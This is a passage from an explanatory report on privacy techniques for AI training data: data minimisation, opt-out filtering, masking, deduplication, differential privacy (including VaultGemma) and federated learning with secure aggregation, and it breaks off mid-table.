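The table has 16 entries, not counting names and outcomes. The lender's model is a salary cut-off, halfway between the lowest salary among those who repaid and the highest among those who didn't. With all the data, the cut-off is €34,500, which sorts all four borrowers correctly. Age, years in the job and health aren't needed, so the lender can delete those 12 entries. It can also delete Ben's and David's salaries, because the cut-off then moves to €36,500 and still sorts everyone correctly. Two of the 16 entries are therefore enough, even with α set at zero.

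Any of the four pairs with one borrower who repaid and one who didn't would work equally well. The same thing happened when Ganesh and colleagues ran one method five times on a real bank's marketing records, deleting three quarters of the entries each time. No two of the resulting datasets overlapped by more than about 26 per cent. A developer can therefore show that it needs some salaries, but not that it needs Carla's in particular.

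Checking every combination of entries is impossible for a table of realistic size, since even 16 entries allow 65,536 combinations. Approximate methods still deleted much of the data. On the bank's records, the best method kept 18.75 per cent of the entries with a 2 per cent drop in accuracy, and 6.25 per cent with a 5 per cent drop.

### Why a small dataset can still identify people

The two salaries left in the lender's table are exact. If Carla's is one of them, anyone who knows what she earns can find her row and learn that she didn't repay. The lender kept salaries because they predict repayment, but the calculation didn't measure how easily they identify people.

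Ganesh and colleagues tested this with an attacker who already has people's original records and tries to match each one to the right row of the reduced data. A score of 1 means the attacker always ranks the right row first. On a set of handwritten digits, the score stayed close to 1 for most methods even with about 80 per cent of the entries deleted. On the bank's records it fell further, though not in proportion to the amount of data deleted. Few real attackers would have the complete originals, so these scores are closer to a worst case than to an everyday risk. But an attacker can also infer some of the deleted entries, because facts about a person tend to be related.

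Deleting all the data on randomly chosen people reliably reduced the risk of re-identification, since nobody can re-identify a person who isn't in the dataset. Deleting whole columns worked badly if the remaining columns were distinctive. Ganesh and colleagues then changed the calculation to favour deleting distinctive entries, which cut that risk on the digits by more than half at the same accuracy.

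The calculation also has to start from the full table, so the lender would need to collect everyone's medical history before learning that it was unnecessary. A small pilot could reduce the number of people affected, but its participants would still have handed over their data.

### A chatbot has no fixed task

The lender has only one thing to predict, whereas the developer of a general chatbot has to choose a set of tests before it can calculate any error. That choice largely determines which data counts as necessary.

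In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained identical small models on different datasets, including their own collection of openly licensed text and FineWeb, a popular set of filtered web pages. The openly licensed text gave better results on tests of academic knowledge but clearly worse results on tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that one of the common-sense tests, HellaSwag, depends heavily on personal blogs, hobbies and sport, which their collection mostly lacks. Whether a developer decides that it needs people's blogs could therefore depend on which of these abilities it tests.

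A developer that wants more data can nearly always find a test on which more data improves the results. So someone else, probably a regulator, would have to choose the tests in advance and decide how much loss in performance is acceptable, and no regulator has done so.

A more modest version is practical now. When Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026, *Apertus 1.5*) built the October 2026 successor to Apertus, the publicly funded Swiss model, they added a new source of text only if it improved results in a small trial. A developer could run the same trial in reverse, deleting one kind of personal data and checking whether any results get worse.

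### Leaving out sites

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) surveys techniques for using less data and sorts them partly by when they apply. Most apply only after a company has the original data, so they can protect people from someone who steals the training set or queries the model, but not from the company. Leaving a site out of the web crawl is one of the few measures that also protect people from the company.

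Developers often start from an archive of web pages that somebody else has crawled. *Apertus* (2025) describes how the Swiss team filtered such archives for the first version of the model. They took the million English and million non-English sites that supplied the most text and downloaded each site's robots.txt file in January 2025. If the file refused AI crawlers, they removed the site's pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the non-English tokens.

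Excluding sites that have opted out seems to have little effect on quality. Dongyang Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, trained 1.5-billion-weight models with and without data from those sites. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, although results in biomedicine got worse when they excluded major publishers.

The filter would remove the epilepsy forum if its owner had blocked AI crawlers in 2024, ten years after the woman posted. If the forum had closed in 2019, there would be no robots.txt file, and the team treated a missing file as permission. Abandoned forums, where nobody is left to object, therefore stay in the training data.

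A stricter rule would discard much more data. Xu and colleagues calculated that keeping only sites whose robots.txt files were on record would discard about 96 per cent of one large collection of web pages with images. Removing only the sites known to object discarded about 2 per cent. Some other image collections don't record which page each picture came from, so this kind of filter can't work on them.

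### Masking names and numbers

Developers usually find personal details by their format. Kandpal and colleagues replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. The *Apertus* pipeline masks email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, but not phone numbers. It leaves mathematics and code untouched because false matches are common there. A false match can ruin a computer program, though it does little harm in a blog post.

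Neither team masks names. Software can recognise most names, but a model trained without any would know nothing about Napoleon. Masking would also leave in statements such as "I have not told my employer" and the kind of indirect clues that GPT-4 used in Staab's earlier experiment with Reddit comments.

Masking is still worth doing. It is cheap, and it takes out the details that a stranger could use most directly.

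### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicate text from training data reduces memorisation without requiring anyone to identify personal data. In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data reproduced training text about a tenth as often when generating text without a prompt. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data roughly a thousand times as often as one that appeared once.

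What deduplication removes depends on what counts as a duplicate. For the Common Pile, two documents are duplicates if they share more than 90 per cent of their 20-word sequences. This rule catches a forum thread copied to another site, but misses a phone number that appears on 500 otherwise different pages, or a sentence from the woman's post that another member quoted in a long reply.

Staab and colleagues warn in their survey that a developer who shrinks a dataset but trains for just as long will repeat the remaining text more often, which makes memorisation more likely. Kandpal and colleagues used some sources up to 16 times to train a model on two trillion tokens from the Common Pile. Using less data protects the people whose text is left out, but it can increase the privacy risk for those whose text remains.

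### Pseudonyms and rounding

A developer training on forum threads could replace each username with an invented one. The model could still learn who was replying to whom and would be less likely to connect the woman's username with her seizures.

The text itself often reveals people's identities. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of usernames, and within days reporters traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. Identifying people this way is much easier now that AI agents like the one Lermen and colleagues tested can do it.

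With tables, the developer can also make the details coarser. If the lender rounds all four salaries to the nearest €10,000, Carla and David both appear as earning €20,000. Someone who knows Carla's salary then has at best a one in two chance of picking her row. A table has "k-anonymity" if at least k people share each combination of identifying details that appears in it, and here k is 2. But Carla and David both failed to repay, so someone who knows her salary can still learn that she didn't repay without knowing which row is hers. A stricter rule, l-diversity, prevents this by requiring each group to contain different outcomes. The lender would then have to group Carla with someone who repaid, which would blur the pattern its model needs.

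### Stopping when more data stops helping

Each extra record usually improves a model less than the one before. In 2022 Divya Shanmugam and colleagues proposed estimating this improvement as data comes in, and stopping collection when the next batch would help too little to justify it. They found that many common estimation methods systematically exaggerate the benefit of more data, which can lead developers to think they need more than they do.

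The method suits a hospital that is recruiting patients for a study. It works less well for language models, because their loss keeps falling as text is added. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, doubling the text from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.029. The next doubling lowers it by 0.024, and the one after that by just under 0.020. A developer that stopped when the next doubling would lower the loss by less than 0.02 would stop at 5.6 trillion tokens. With a limit of 0.01, it would continue to about 90 trillion, if the formula held that far and that much text existed. Halving the limit in this case multiplies the data by 16, so a company could justify almost any amount of data by choosing a suitable limit.

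### Replacing real records with synthetic ones

A developer can train a generator on real records and then use its output in place of those records. A hospital might create artificial patient records with the same mix of ages and diagnoses as its real ones, and share the artificial records with a company.

The hospital still needs real records to train the generator, which can memorise them like any other model. According to Staab and colleagues, the risk is greatest when the generator learns from only a few examples. This is a problem for patients with rare diseases, who are the easiest to recognise. Theresa Stadler and colleagues attacked synthetic tables in 2022 and found that they offered no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation methods. A formal privacy guarantee requires training the generator with differential privacy.

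Synthetic text for training language models usually comes from another language model that was trained on scraped web pages. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out of the Common Pile because nobody has established whether a developer can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. Xu and colleagues accept some synthetic text, including machine translations.

### How good the resulting models are

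The Common Pile contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Kandpal and colleagues used it to train two versions of Comma, a model with 7 billion weights. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at programming. The second, trained on two trillion, was competitive with Meta's Llama 2. Both generally did worse than Qwen3 8B, but that model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effects of licensing and quantity. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) presents TinyComma, a smaller successor with 1.8 billion weights, which did best among open models of its size on the tasks tested.

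Apertus is a more ambitious attempt. Its first version was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, and the 2026 version added up to 4 trillion more, along with images and sound. The table shows some of Xu and colleagues' results, in per cent, for the smaller of its two sizes with extended reasoning switched off.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
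|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.5 | 67.1 | 72.4 | 83.7 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 59.4 | 46.4 | 56.9 | 74.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.1 | 82.8 | 75.0 | 84.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 41.2 | 59.4 | 36.6 | 71.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 68.8 | 81.6 | 65.1 | 88.3 |

The small Apertus is clearly useful, and it follows instructions better than the others. The larger one, with 70 billion weights, compares less well. It scored 76.5 per cent on general knowledge, while Google's Gemma 4 scored 90.5 per cent with less than half as many weights. Respecting opt-outs probably explains little of that gap, because it made only a small difference in Fan and colleagues' controlled trial. The models also differ in training methods and budget.

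The Apertus team also changed the training itself to reduce memorisation. A technique called goldfish loss skips about one token in 50 when calculating the error, so the model is not trained to predict that token. The preceding 50 tokens determine whether a token is skipped, so the same tokens are skipped each time an identical passage appears. When the model reproduces a long passage, it may get a skipped token wrong and then diverge from the original text. The technique protects short details much less. If a phone number takes up four tokens, the chance that at least one of them is skipped is only about 8 per cent (1 − 0.98^4).

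For images and sound, Xu and colleagues rely largely on the filtering each dataset's publishers did. Such filtering can miss personal data, as when CommonPool's blurring tool missed some faces.

GPT-NL, a Dutch project, is stricter about permission than Apertus. Its developers look for a licence or an agreement, whereas the Apertus team uses web pages unless the site has objected. GPT-NL's public collection has 36 billion Dutch tokens, plus English, German, Danish and code, according to *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026). News publishers and other partners supplied about 25 billion more. TNO (2026), the Dutch research organisation that leads the project, puts the budget at €13.5 million and reports that the model already summarises better than GPT-3.

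That is a low standard for 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* compared it with the small Apertus model on four Dutch tests, and Apertus scored higher on all four. GPT-NL barely beat random guessing on factual knowledge. The figures date from before its developers fine-tuned it to follow instructions, so it may have improved. But they suggest that a developer with a small budget who waits for permission to use data currently ends up with a much worse model.

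### An open licence is not consent

These projects mainly aimed to solve a copyright problem. Kandpal and colleagues left out several well-known collections because they couldn't be confident that the licence came from the copyright holder. They had no similar check for the people the text describes.

The Common Pile includes 40 million pages of American court decisions, which anyone may copy. A judgment about a disability claim can name the claimant and describe her illness in detail, and the filters would remove her email address but not her diagnosis. The collection also includes public chat logs going back to 2004 and questions from Stack Exchange, a group of advice sites whose users agree to an open licence when they post. The people those users wrote about did not agree to any of this, and Kandpal and colleagues accept that even people who chose such a licence may never have thought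 about AI training.

Paying publishers for text doesn't require the consent of the people described in it. According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), Dutch publishers are supplying articles from more than 30 national and regional news titles for the model. If one of those papers reported that a local woman had crashed her car during a seizure, the publisher could license the article even if she had refused to speak to the reporter.

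## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any single record in its training data. Unlike a filter, it does not have to detect personal details, because the limit applies whatever the record contains.

### The definition

Suppose a developer trains a model on data that includes one post by the woman with epilepsy, then trains it again from scratch on the same data without the post. Training involves chance, so each run could end in many different models. Under differential privacy, the two runs must have almost the same chance of ending in any particular one. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide mostly by Google researchers, give the standard definition. For any set S of possible models:

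chance of a model in S with the post ≤ e^ε × (chance of a model in S without the post) + δ

The same must hold if "with" and "without" are swapped, and for every record in the data. A smaller ε (epsilon) requires the two chances to be closer. δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare failures, which developers usually set below one divided by the number of records.

The definition also limits what an observer can learn. Suppose the woman's employer suspects that her post was in the data and examines the finished model. If δ is small enough to ignore, the rules of probability give:

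odds after examining the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

With ε = 2, the odds can rise by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 7.4. A suspicion of 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 99) can rise to at most about 7 per cent (7.4 to 99), and a suspicion of 50 per cent (even odds) to about 88 per cent (7.4 to 1). The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| ε | A 1% suspicion becomes at most | A 50% suspicion becomes at most |
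|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Ponomareva and colleagues describe ε values under one as strong and values under ten as reasonable. At ten, the formula allows an attacker's faint suspicion to become near certainty. However, this limit covers even an attacker who knows every other record in the data, and real attackers rarely know nearly that much. A developer who picks a high ε is relying on attackers knowing less, rather than on the mathematical guarantee.

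A model trained with differential privacy can still learn patterns that many people share. If a chatbot trained this way learns from thousands of posts that people who suddenly give up driving sometimes have epilepsy, it can infer from the woman's question about commuting that she may have it, whether or not her own post was in the data. The technique therefore limits leaks from training data but does nothing to prevent attribute inference or steering.

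### How the training works

Developers usually get the guarantee from DP-SGD, a modified version of ordinary training. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It picks a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example, instead of one for the whole batch.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking it to a fixed maximum length, C, if it is longer than that.
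4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to the total for every weight.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the weights as usual.

A gradient's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers, one for each weight. Suppose the clipping limit C is 1, most examples have gradients about 0.8 long, and the woman's post is so unusual that its gradient is 20 long. In ordinary training, her post would change the weights 25 times as much as a typical one. Clipping cuts its gradient's length to 1, so the total changes by at most 1 if the developer leaves the post out. The noise then hides a change of that size. The noise's standard deviation is C times the noise multiplier, and a larger multiplier gives a smaller ε.

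Each step reveals a little more, so the developer has to keep track of the total ε, a task called privacy accounting. The simplest method is addition. If each of 100,000 steps has an ε of 0.001, the total is 100, which is useless. But it is very unlikely that every step gives away as much as its limit allows, and a formula called advanced composition takes advantage of this. For k steps with the same ε:

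total ε = ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ′)) + k × ε × (e^ε − 1)

Here δ′ is an extra allowance for failure. If it is one in ten billion, the total for the same 100,000 steps is only about 2.2. Modern accounting software gets tighter figures, partly by factoring in the random choice of batches, since an observer can't tell which steps used the post.

### Why it needs huge batches and costs accuracy

The program adds noise to every weight, so a bigger model gets more noise in total. VaultGemma, a private model that Google released in September 2025, has 1 billion weights and was trained with a noise multiplier of 0.614. Its total noise has a length of about 19,400 times C (0.614 × √1,000,000,000), where C is the maximum length of one example's gradient. The gradients from a batch of 1,000 examples would add up to at most 1,000 times C, far less than the noise. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000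 examples, each a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

Batches of this size take a great deal of computing power. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took 100,000 adjustments to the weights, and that for each one, 2,048 of Google's AI chips processed 64 rounds of four sequences apiece. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the whole run took a little over half as much computation as training Chinchilla, which has 70 times as many weights.

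Clipping and noise also make the model less accurate. The examples whose influence clipping reduces most can be the most informative ones, such as a page containing a fact new to the model. Noise then hides patterns that only a few examples share. Because the training program can't distinguish rare facts from private details, it suppresses both.

### How good VaultGemma is

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion for each 1,024-token sequence. The table compares some of its scores, in per cent, with those of Gemma 3 1B (a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy) and GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019).

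| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is widest for trivia, which would make sense if private training suppresses rare facts. In the blog post *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say the model is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. That seems about right, although GPT-2 does clearly better than VaultGemma on HellaSwag. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

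VaultGemma also makes more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. The figure for GPT-2 was 39.1 per cent, even though its training ended before the articles were written. When a privately trained model has failed to learn something, it often states something untrue instead of leaving it out, which is a serious fault when the subject is a person.

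VaultGemma still seems to be the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. Ramesh and colleagues used it as their example of private pre-training in September 2026, and there is no sign of a larger one since.

Sinha and colleagues at Google gave VaultGemma the openings of about a million passages from its training data. It completed none, while every ordinary Gemma model completed some. They spread the sample evenly across the data, so it probably contained few passages that appear many times. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent exactly, compared with 10.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. In one case VaultGemma produced the second half of a long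 random-looking code, which it could hardly have guessed. This doesn't break the privacy guarantee, which treats every copy of a passage as a separate record, but it does show that Google's test missed the repeated text most at risk.

### Scaling laws for private models

VaultGemma's unusual combination of a small model and very large batches follows from experiments in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). McKenna and colleagues trained models with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for ordinary training predicts the loss from the number of weights and tokens. For private training, McKenna and colleagues predict it from the number of weights, the number of steps and the "noise-batch ratio", which is the noise left in the averaged gradient after dividing by the batch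 size.

A developer can lower this ratio by accepting a higher ε, using more computing power or getting data from more people, but increasing only one of the three soon stops helping. With 100 million people's data and an ε of 1, computation beyond about 10^20 operations hardly improves the model, whereas models trained without differential privacy keep improving well past that point. The best size for the private model at 10^20 operations is only 114 million weights.

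The best private models are also much smaller for the same amount of computation. For 10^22 operations, McKenna and colleagues recommend about 100 million weights, a hundredth of the best size for ordinary training. They usually recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per weight, compared with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. VaultGemma was trained on about 53,000 tokens per weight, counting repeats. The experiments used models that fill in missing words, so the results might not have applied to chatbots. But a revised version of the scaling laws predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1 per cent.

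McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-weight model well could require data from a billion people, even with a fairly weak privacy guarantee (ε of about 10). This is hard to reconcile with data minimisation. Each person is better hidden in a larger group, so differential privacy gives developers a reason to collect data about more people. It also doesn't affect whether they obtained the data fairly.

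The size of the crowd in which each example is hidden also depends on what the developer counts as an example. Google counted sequences, and VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make nearly 13 billion sequences, more than the number of people alive.

### A sequence is not a person

If the woman wrote one short post, VaultGemma's guarantee would cover it well. But people who join a support forum may write there for years, and other members quote them. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard bound for someone who appears in k sequences:

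ε for k sequences = k × ε

δ for k sequences = δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For ten sequences, ε is 20. Since e^20 is about 485 million, an observer could go from a faint suspicion to near certainty without violating the bound. δ rises from one in nine billion to 0.8 per cent. At 13 sequences δ passes 1, the highest possible probability, so the formula no longer guarantees any privacy.

Google's sampling could put the same document into VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and the differential privacy guarantee applies to each copy separately.

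These figures show that the guarantee proves little about a person, but they don't predict how much the model will leak. Chua and colleagues note that tighter bounds exist for DP-SGD. McKenna and colleagues cite research in which training with an ε above 1,000 still defended against attempts to reconstruct records, though reconstructing a record is much harder than telling whether it was used. Someone who appears in ten sequences probably keeps some protection, but nobody can tell from ε how much.

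### Guarantees for each user

A developer can avoid this problem by treating everything one user wrote as a single record. Chua and colleagues tested this approach by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The typical sender had two emails in the data, but one sender had 5,049, so a guarantee for each email would protect the typical sender fairly well and the most prolific one hardly at all.

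They tried two ways of giving every sender the same guarantee. One keeps a limited number of emails per sender and adds enough noise to hide all of them. The other chooses senders instead of emails for each batch, averages each sender's gradients and clips the average, so that a prolific writer counts for no more than anyone else. They measured the results by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. With ε at 8, the two methods reached about 28.5 and 29.9, compared with 19.5 without privacy. With ε at 1, both reached about 34.

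That is a large loss of quality, but a company that trains on its customers' chats should still prefer this kind of guarantee to a prompt-level one. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states that its own guarantee "protects one prompt, not one person", so someone who uses a chatbot every day would get little protection from it.

User accounts don't correspond exactly to people either. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that a person with two accounts may have an ε of 2 instead of 1, which is tolerable. More seriously, the guarantee covers what a user wrote, but not what others, such as the woman's sister, wrote about that user.

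A guarantee for each person is practically impossible for scraped text, because nobody knows which of billions of pages concern the same person. To find out, a developer would have to build an index of people, which would itself be a privacy risk.

### Private fine-tuning on an ordinary model

Many developers apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning. The base model has already learned grammar and many facts, so it has less to learn from the private data and can tolerate the noise better. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026), for example, applies the method to a model that completes programmers' code, so that the model can learn from a private project without exposing that project's code.

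Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four small models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated up to 50 times. They then prompted each model with the words that came before each detail. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the details that had appeared ten times. Clipping without noise delayed the leaks but didn't reliably stop them. With full DP-SGD and an ε of 5, none of the models reproduced any of the details, even those repeated 50 times. Multiplying ε by 50 repetitions would give 250, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy.

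Noor and colleagues report that private training made the models less useful, to varying degrees. A model that learns less from its data also has less to leak, so a developer who finds no leaks should check that the model is still useful.

Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect the data used to pre-train the base model. If a hospital fine-tunes Llama this way on patients' notes, the guarantee covers the notes but not a forum post that Llama memorised during pre-training. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. The guarantee does still protect the patients' notes, though, and the hospital couldn't have kept the forum post out of Llama's pre-training data.

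### Private synthetic data

The hospital could instead fine-tune a generator with differential privacy, have it write artificial notes and share only the notes. Later use of the notes doesn't increase ε, because no calculation on a differentially private result can reveal more about the original records than the result already did. Researchers can therefore read the notes, correct them and train any number of ordinary models on them. Sharing the notes is also safer than sharing the generator, because the hospital can delete the generator so that outsiders can't attack it.

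The method can work well for simple text. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes how Yue and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Yelp reviews with differential privacy and had it write new ones. The new reviews were almost as useful for training a classifier as those from a model fine-tuned without differential privacy, and that model reproduced planted secrets 80 per cent of the time. But reviews are short and repetitive, and medical notes would be harder to imitate.

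Ponomareva and colleagues advise having at least tens of thousands of records for private fine-tuning, which rules it out for rare diseases. They describe an alternative called private evolution, which requires no further training. An existing model writes candidate notes without access to the real ones. The hospital matches each real note to the candidate it most resembles, counts the matches for each candidate, and adds noise to the counts. The model then writes variations on the candidates with the highest counts. After several rounds, the candidates start to resemble the real notes. This can work with little data and a strict ε, but only if the model's original training covered the subject well.

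Another alternative is to put different real notes into many separate prompts and combine the model's predictions for the next token, adding some randomness to hide any one note's effect. Every generated token adds to the total ε, so a limit on ε also limits how much text the hospital can generate.

With any of these methods, the hospital has to choose what the guarantee covers. A patient with epilepsy may have 30 notes, so the hospital should treat each patient, not each note, as one record. The noise can also distort the data. Ponomareva and colleagues mention interviews in which economists, medical researchers and other data specialists worried that the noise would lead them to wrong conclusions. Someone who finds a rare side effect in artificial notes should confirm it in the real notes before acting.

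### Private facts that many people repeat

Even a guarantee for each user offers little protection when many people write about the same secret. Suppose a local newspaper reports that a woman crashed her car during a seizure, and 300 people discuss it online. The model can then learn her diagnosis the way it learns the capital of Mongolia, without depending much on any one person's post.

Google's researchers accept this. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in a single training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. Defenders of the technique can reply that a model has to learn from repetition to learn anything, and that counting how often a fact appears can't show whether it is private or general knowledge. They can also point out that the protection weakens gradually. If five relatives mention the woman's illness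 in their chats, the ε for that fact is at most about five times as high as for a fact that only one of them mentions.

This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it does little to help the woman. The people whose secrets spread furthest get the least protection, and they are often people whom others have exposed on purpose, for example by publishing their address or intimate photographs. In 2022 Hannah Brown and colleagues argued that the ideal guarantee would cover each secret, however many people repeat it. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this unrealistic for now, because software would have to work out what counts as a secret and where it begins and ends. What counts as a secret depends on the setting in Nissenbaum's account of privacy, so the same sentence about a seizure could be acceptable on the forum and a violation in the newspaper.

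## Federated learning

A developer that trains with differential privacy usually still holds a copy of everyone's data. Federated learning avoids this by leaving the data on people's phones, or on the computers of separate organisations such as hospitals. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the weights.

### One round with three phones

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). One of their examples was a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. Private messages are better training material for this than Wikipedia, but they contain passwords and secrets that a company may have good reasons not to collect.

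Their algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds:

1. The server picks some phones at random and sends them the current model.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own messages, often going through them several times.
3. Each phone sends back its new weights.
4. The server averages them, giving more influence to phones with more data.

With three phones, the formula for each weight is:

new weight = (n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + n₃ × w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

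Here n is the number of messages on a phone and w is the weight it sends back. Suppose the weight starts at 0.50.

| Phone | Messages | Weight after training | Change | Change × messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.90 | +0.40 | 40 |
| B | 300 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 30 |
| C | 600 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −30 |

The new weight is (90 + 180 + 270) / 1,000, or 0.54. A plain average would be 0.65, because phone A would count as much as phone C despite having far fewer messages. The phones could also send just the figures in the last column. These add up to 40, or 0.04 per message, and adding 0.04 to the starting weight gives 0.54 again.

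Phones have slow connections and usually take part only while charging and on wifi. McMahan and colleagues therefore had each phone do a lot of training between exchanges with the server, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Averaging the phones' models works because every phone starts from the same model. When they averaged two models that started from different random weights, the result was much worse than either.

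### What an update can reveal

Messages that stay on the phone can still leak through the update, because the update depends on them. McMahan and colleagues pointed this out themselves. In a very simple language model, each word has its own weights, which change only if the word appears in the training text. If a phone's update changes the weights for "seizure" and "neurologist", whoever runs the server can tell that the phone's owner typed those words. In larger models, many words affect the same weights, which makes recovering the words harder but not impossible.

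Researchers have mostly tested the risk on photographs. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, September 2026) reported recovering 94 to 100 per cent of ImageNet photographs in batches of up to 128, using only the update from an honestly trained network. An attacker who also tampered with the model could recover more than 90 per cent in batches of several hundred. Earlier attacks of this type recovered about half of a batch of 100, even with tampering. But the new results apply to a single training step, and a phone that takes many steps before sending an update should be harder to attack.

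*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about another type of attack. It found that reconstructing images was "improbable" with modern image models in realistic settings, even from a batch of one. Three of the five researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but their result is compatible with the later one because the attacks work differently. The result is only limited reassurance, since an attacker can choose whichever method works.

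Sending smaller updates doesn't reliably protect privacy either. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) reports reconstructing images in batches of 4 and 16 when participants shared only the updates to a small set of added weights. The literature review in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also cites attacks on language models and leaks that build up over many training rounds.

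### Adding up updates without seeing them

The server needs only the total of 40, not the three numbers that add up to it. In 2017, Kallista Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a practical method, called secure aggregation, for giving the server only that total.

Each pair of phones first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. Suppose A and B agree on 70, A and C on 25, and B and C on 90. In each pair, one phone adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it.

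| Phone | True figure | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +70 + 25 | 135 |
| B | 30 | −70 + 90 | 50 |
| C | −30 | −25 − 90 | −145 |
| Total | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The server can add up the last column but can't work out any phone's true figure from it. In practice, the phones use a different mask for every weight, drawn from a range so large that the masked figures look random. They can send their message counts in the same way, so the server can divide by 1,000.

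Phones often drop out. If C's battery dies before it reports, the server has 185 instead of 70, because the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel. To prepare for this, the phones give one another pieces of their secret keys. If C disappears, the others send their pieces of C's key to the server, which rebuilds C's masks and subtracts the extra 115.

That creates a new danger if C was only slow, because its −145 might arrive after the server has recovered C's masks, which total −115. The server could then calculate that C's true figure was −30. To prevent this, each phone adds a second mask that it shares with nobody, as *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains. The other phones help the server remove either C's shared masks, if C dropped out, or its private one, if C reported, but never both.

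Secure aggregation doesn't protect C's figure if the server secretly controls A and B, because the server can subtract their figures from the total. *Images in Motion?* (2025) warns that an attacker who knows which users took part might be able to separate their updates. The work also grows quickly with the number of phones, since 6,500 phones form about 21 million pairs. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version that reduces the load by having each phone share masks with only a few others.

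### Noise, and who has to be trusted

Masks hide the individual updates, but the finished model can still memorise something that only one phone contributed. Preventing this requires differential privacy, in which each phone limits the size of its update and someone adds noise to the total. The protection this gives depends on who adds the noise.

| Method | What the server receives | What the phone's owner has to trust |
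|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging alone | Each phone's update | The company not to inspect or keep the updates |
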